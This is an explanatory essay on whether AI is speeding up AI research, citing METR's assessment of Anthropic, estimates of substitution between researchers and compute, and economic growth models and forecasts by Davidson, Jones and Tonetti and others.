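Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more to sustain these initial gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress initially requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. After several months of faster progress, Cotra thinks the requirement may have risen to about ten times, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times with the company's internal models.

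Working ten times as fast is worth more than having ten times as many researchers if λ is below one, because one faster person does not duplicate anyone's work.

Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The company has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40 times if the staff reports are accurate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast, in which case the reported gain would be nearly enough.

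### Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up

Another approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

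METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. In late 2025, when progress first sped up, other factors probably contributed more.

The estimate uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put progress since October 2025 at roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark results alone give 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

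Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but called an overall factor of two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

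Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Cotra, the redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

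The size of the speed-up also depends on the index's scale. As with chess ratings, twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean twice as much progress in research skill. The benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving faster than in open-ended research.

Even so, the estimate is more direct evidence about the loop than the share of code that AI writes. It measures the models that the research produced, and AI companies have more reason to care about better models than about more code. It also fits the worked example, in which researchers must work nine times as fast to double progress, close to the 12 times that staff report. But the staff figure is informal and the example's weights are assumptions, so this agreement only weakly supports either number.

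### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The worked example used an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and computing power. If it were 0.5 instead, unlimited research labour could at most double research effort while computing power stayed fixed. Software would then improve at most twice as fast, and overall progress would speed up by at most a factor of 1.5. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled mainly because of AI, computing power may be easier to replace than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI may be helping researchers make better use of it.

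Whitfill and Wu based the two estimates of this elasticity in the previous section on data from a panel of leading AI companies. Their method relies on computing power becoming cheaper relative to researchers. The more companies respond by increasing computing power per researcher, the easier it is to substitute one input for the other.

The estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu measured computing power in two ways. They got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power that companies use for research, and about zero when they divided this total by the amount needed for an experiment at the scale of a frontier model.

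For example, suppose a company's research computing power and the computing power needed for a frontier training run both grow 100-fold, while the number of researchers stays the same. Each researcher then has 100 times as much computing power by the first measure, but can still run only the same number of frontier-scale experiments by the second. Depending on the measure, the same company records are therefore evidence that computing power has replaced a lot of labour or almost none.

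The right measure depends on whether researchers need to test ideas at full scale. They can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but other improvements only help at large scale. Chan and colleagues explain that if full-scale tests are necessary, better algorithms alone do not remove the limit, because they make research and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion. The company can run larger experiments on the same chips, but the frontier models those experiments need to match grow just as much.

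TasteVal provides a small but more direct test of substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of waiting for results. The model searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set rules for when to stop an experiment early. It used chip time about 1.38 times as efficiently to reach the same scores, but the total cost was 53% higher.

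The 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. But if the effect is real, additional AI labour can replace some of the computing power that experiments use, even if each experiment still needs the same number of chips. How much computing power it could replace is unknown, since better planning cannot replace every experiment.

### How to tell whether the loop sustains itself

Faster progress alone does not show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI continuing to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Anthropic's staff and computing power have both been growing, so its faster progress does not meet this definition. A single jump in automation could also double the pace of research, after which the pace might stop rising.

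Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the loop's strength with elasticities that researchers can estimate directly, without a full model of research tasks. For example, if λ and β are both one and staff and chips are fixed, growth accelerates only if doubling an AI system's technology level more than doubles research effort.

A company could test this by giving similar teams the same computing power but different generations of AI models, then comparing how much each team improves the software. Ordinary company records are harder to interpret because companies usually get better models, more staff and more chips at the same time. Chan and colleagues, citing an analysis by Cunningham and colleagues, wrote in a September 2026 paper that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

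Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can pick apples up to a certain height and only people can reach the higher ones. Tadepalli points out that this model treats AI labour as abundant, so it leaves out how efficient AI researchers are and focuses on what they can do. If AI quickly picks everything within reach, progress will speed up for a while and then depend on people again, unless the resulting improvements also let AI reach higher.

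In this picture, the kinds of improvement AI finds matter as well as how quickly it finds them. TasteVal takes a step towards measuring those kinds by classifying submissions. Few models before mid-2026 submitted anything that changed a published method, but the share of such submissions tends to rise with the compute multiplier. If AI is starting to find harder improvements, original contributions should eventually appear in tests that give models more time and computing power.

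### Proposals for reporting research automation

Much of the evidence that could settle these questions exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to them and to independent auditors. They argue that existing rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what to report. The proposed measures would cover:

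- **The strength of the loop:** how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, and how much experiments, data, training time and hard-to-automate tasks slow progress.
- **The start of an explosion:** the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency.
- **Human oversight:** how companies decide to give AI a larger role in research, how they supervise it, and any incidents that involve their internal systems.

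The spending figures would be particularly useful for estimating r, because Ho and Whitfill had to base their weight for computing power on spending data from one company. Separating the computing power used to run AI researchers from that used to run experiments would also show how much research labour companies are replacing.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent auditors to work inside AI companies, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants and large banks. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass some threshold of ability.

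In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach this independent judgement because it saw private data. Anthropic said it redacted the main assessment to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Confidential reports to a regulator could include some of that information without revealing it to competitors, though the public would still have to rely on the regulator's conclusions.

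Reporting rules would also need precise definitions. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, but AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with high-level supervision in August. If a rule required companies to report the share of research done by AI without defining it, Anthropic could report either number.

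## Simulations and forecasts for the whole economy

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but no similar speed-up has appeared yet in gross domestic product (GDP), an economy's total output. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on total US productivity growth appeared small as of about June 2026. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes.

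Economists use simulations to estimate when faster research might affect GDP. Their results range from explosive growth within six years of automating software research to a slight acceleration over half a century.

### How little automation an explosion might need

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put numbers into their condition for explosive growth, which adds up the feedback from automating goods production and each kind of research.

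| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% |
| Chip research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |

The low figures come mainly from the high returns assumed for chip research. Suppose that returns to research are 5 for chips and 1 for software, and that general research has the values used earlier. Full automation of every sector would then give a sum of about 7.5, of which chip research supplies 5. Growth explodes when the sum exceeds one, so automating 1/7.5 of the tasks, or 13%, is enough. If the returns to chip research were only 1, the threshold for all sectors would rise to 28%.

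Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long an economy above the threshold takes to reach a singularity, which they read as growth of more than 200% a year:

| What AI automates | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 15% of tasks in every sector | About 16 years |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | About 9 years |
| All of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | About 6 years |

The paper's main text swaps the first two results, but more automation should bring the singularity sooner in this model. The last case is the fastest even though its feedback terms add up to 1.3, compared with 1.5 for 20% automation everywhere. This is probably because software starts out improving much faster than other technology.

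These dates depend on the generous assumptions that automation arrives suddenly and that companies then invest at very high rates. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at one, so the tasks people still do don't cap output. If σ were 0.5, automating 13% of labour tasks could raise a sector's total labour input by at most 32%, however many AI workers companies ran. Growth would then fade unless automation kept spreading to more tasks.

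### What automation contributed to past growth

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model around weak links and found a much slower acceleration. They last revised the paper in November 2026.

The analysis begins with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and a firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people. The switch itself therefore saves nothing, and the gain comes as the machines keep improving. For example, a task might cost $100 whether a clerk or a computer does it. If the computer then improves 3.6% a year faster than the clerk, after ten years the task costs about 30% less than it would have with the clerk, other things equal.

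To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each year. For US private business, this gave the following history:

| Year | Tasks that machines did | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

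They also assumed that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. With σ at 0.3, the March 2026 version finds that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

These results are sensitive to the measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". At σ = 0.1, the share of lost growth falls to 57%. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the method could no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

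The headline estimate has also changed. The January version found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributed around half of past economic growth, a broader measure than TFP growth, to automation.

### Two simulated futures

In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti make automation depend on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output allows more research. Research uses ordinary output, so automating the production of goods also automates the production of ideas. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to the values for the US economy in earlier sections.

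They ran the model with two speeds of improvement. In the first, machines improve as they have across private business. In the second, machines in every sector improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The results from the March version are:

| | History continues | Every sector like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity growth, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
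| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | Infinite if machines can do every task |

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the scenario where past trends continue, these two paths are almost identical for 75 years. Economic data from the next few decades might therefore be of little help in predicting whether growth will eventually explode.

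The strength of the whole loop is a number Φ, the percentage by which a 1% rise in total output eventually raises income per person through research and automation. Below one, income per person settles at a growth rate of

g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Above one, growth explodes. The March version puts Φ at 0.95 if history continues and 2.06 if every sector resembles computing. With population growing 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to growth of 19% a year in the very long run, but a Φ of 0.90 leads to only 9%.

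In the slow case, Φ is close enough to the threshold for small errors to matter. The March version states that capital's share of income settles at 36%, but its formula and listed parameters give 41%. A 41% share would raise Φ to about 1.13, and growth would eventually explode instead of settling at 19%.

The correction would make little difference this century, however. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

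time = 1 / ((Φ − 1) · starting growth rate)

With Φ at 1.13 and growth starting at 2%, this is more than 350 years. In the fast case it is only 23 years, but about 40 in the full simulation, because machines must first take over the remaining weak links.

The fast case also started in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the usual US rate. The US economy has not followed that path, since TFP in private nonfarm business grew 1% a year from 2019 to 2025. The 2060 date is therefore easier to interpret as about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers.

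Later revisions raised growth in the fast case. In slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) showed growth reaching 13%. Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates this to 2040. The slow case hardly changed, with growth still between 2% and 3% for decades.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones illustrates weak links with an extreme example. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so an economy with unlimited software would be only about 2% richer. The general formula in the paper with Tonetti is

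output gain factor = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP spent on the tasks that become unlimited. The 2% result holds when σ is one half. The table also shows the gain from unlimited output on half of all the work people do, which accounts for about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti use this as a stand-in for automating all cognitive work.

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
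|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% richer | 14% richer |
| 0.3 | 0.9% richer | 19% richer |
| 0.5 | 2% richer | 50% richer |
| 0.75 | 6% richer | 3.4 times as rich |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The history of computers supports the idea behind these numbers. Jones notes that information technology's share of the US economy stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025, because prices fell almost as fast as use grew.

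But the 2% figure covers only the tasks that software already does, with everything else held fixed. AI software might also take over tasks that people do now, or find ideas that improve drugs, batteries and robots. The calculation shows that a software explosion would add little to GDP without those further effects, but it cannot show how large they would be.

The example also helps explain the gap between the two models. Davidson and colleagues set σ at one, so once AI can do some of the tasks in goods production, a software explosion that makes AI labour unlimited also makes output unlimited, whereas weak links would cap the gain in output.

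Jones considers both dramatic acceleration and "business as usual" possible over the next 25 years or so. Electricity, engines and the internet all automated work, but US income per person kept growing about 2% a year. Those inventions may have kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find, and AI could be the next to do so. Jones still expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

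Jones began working at the AI company Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. According to the author's note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the published article, Anthropic approached Jones after the article had reached the proof stage.

### Simulations with several scenarios

GATE, a model Epoch AI released in 2025, replaces the sudden shock with gradual automation. Investors decide how much to spend on computing power. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Expanding investment quickly is costly in the model, which slows the loop. Users can change the assumptions and compare the resulting paths. This helps them work out what a set of beliefs about AI implies, but it provides little evidence that the beliefs are right.

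Anthropic published economic scenarios in 2026, labelled "modest", "substantial" and "extreme". The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, point out that growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario and stays well within single digits in the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year, which matches only the extreme scenario.

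### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from how quickly machines take over tasks and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back output. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person in the model of Jones and Tonetti is approximately

g = growth in people's own productivity + x/(1−σ)

Here x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks that need people shrinks. This is the same weak-link term as in the earlier model of steady automation. Between 1950 and 2023, x averaged about 1.7%. If people's own productivity grows 0.5% a year, the following rates of automation would be needed for faster growth:

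| Growth in income per person | x needed if σ = 0.3 | x needed if σ = 0.5 | x needed if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 21% | 15% | 5.9% |

With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% would require automation about four times as fast as in the past, and growth of 30% about twelve times as fast. Machines would also have to become productive and plentiful enough to do the newly automated tasks.

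The table also helps to test values of σ. At σ = 0.8, the historical rate of automation should have produced growth of about 9% a year, more than four times what the United States achieved. If σ were one and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would have risen along with the share of tasks that machines did, from 33% to 81%. It actually rose from 35% to 42%. If ChatGPT's estimates of automation are even roughly right, weak links have greatly limited growth in the past, and simulations that leave them out are likely to overstate the effect of partial automation.

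Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links exist but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots could do most human work by about 2030. On this view, once machines do all the necessary tasks, substitution between human and machine tasks will no longer matter, and the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy. Bayesian Investor also objects that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

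Recent automation can be much faster than the historical average. At Anthropic, the share of research work that still needed close human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in five months of 2026. But this was one AI company, and most of its research happens on computers. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building. The disagreement about robots therefore matters more for GDP than the disagreement about how soon AI can do AI research.

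The models also start from different rates of technological progress. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, machines become about 4% more productive each year if historical trends continue, or 10% if every sector resembles computing. AI software has recently become two to three times as efficient each year. Davidson and colleagues model AI software separately, so their feedback loop starts out much faster.

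Among other criticisms of the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that it cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular, because it has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy. A separate stock of AI ideas would make AI labour grow faster, but how much this raised GDP would still depend on how many tasks AI could do.

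Coey also expects companies to direct research towards the tasks that hold them back, whereas new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in proportion. Removing a bottleneck that limits a whole industry would be profitable, but a strong incentive does not guarantee quick results. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

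AI might also change the idea production function, for example by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries. If this lowered β from 3 to 2, the feedback strength Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. But if growth still started at 2%, the rough formula implies that the explosion would be more than a century away. A lower β would bring explosive growth soon only if something else sped up the economy first.

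Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour that companies can accumulate through investment. This alone would change less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at individual tasks. Digital workers would speed up growth if they improved faster than other machines or could do the tasks that other machines cannot.

Coey also proposes letting people and machines work on the same task. This could weaken the bottlenecks because AI would make people more productive at the tasks that still need them. In the slow case, Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year. Each percentage point added to that rate would raise growth in the formula above by about one point, before any further feedback. Coey does not build a model with these changes, so their combined effect is unknown.

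### What forecasters expect

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035 and divided the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) uses this collection to show how far apart the two groups are. They still disagree despite incentives to find common ground. The article suggests that the cause may be the groups' starting beliefs more than their beliefs about AI.

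The collection is not a representative survey. People who expect dramatic changes may be more likely to publish a forecast, and staff at AI companies have a financial interest in the technology's success. Economists may in turn rely too much on the long record of steady growth. The forecasts also use different measures and periods:

| Forecaster | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Less than 0.1 points added to yearly TFP growth | Decade from 2024 |
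| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, economists | 0.7 points added to yearly TFP growth | Decade from 2024 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline | Next 10–15 years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something like 10–15% a year | No date given |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year | By 2040 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | Could reach 30% a year or more | Decade from 2024 |
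| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Output doubling, possibly every year | 2030s |

Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's article, supports the lower forecasts, even though the article accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

Moll and Imas also expect rapid progress in AI. They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be after 15 years before choosing a growth rate. For the economy to double in that time, it must grow by an average of 4.7% a year. To become ten times as large, it must average 16.6%, a rate that would make it a hundred times as large after 30 years. Because growth would have to rise gradually from about 2%, it would need to exceed these averages towards the end of the 15 years.

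They accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, since automation can remove labour as a bottleneck. In their view, such growth within 10 to 15 years would need all of the following assumptions to hold:

- **Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.** In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, even improvement at the speed of the computer industry leaves growth below 10% for about two decades.
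- **People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** They may instead spend more of their income on scarce land, or on care and performances that they want from other people, which would slow growth as in Baumol's argument.
- **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** This matters for the six-year and nine-year dates from Davidson and colleagues, which assume very high investment.
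- **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.** The simulations leave such losses out. In an abstract for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that weak links make attacks more harmful, because damage to one link, such as the financial system, can disrupt everything that depends on it.
- **AI research makes technology grow explosively.** The measured returns to research neither establish this nor rule it out.

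This list is a useful check on forecasts that consider only AI's abilities, but the last assumption is not strictly necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers that can do every job could be enough for growth of 30% a year. The assumptions are also connected. AI that sped up research might design better robots, which would make automation across the economy more likely. Multiplying the five probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the chance of double-digit growth.

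Moll and Imas have bet money that real GDP per person in the United States will grow less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet gives them a reason to be careful, but it tests only part of their argument. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years, so growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict their forecast, but they would still win the bet. They could also win in 2033 and be proved wrong a few years later. If they lose, growth will have reached 15% within about seven years, faster than in either future that Jones and Tonetti simulated.
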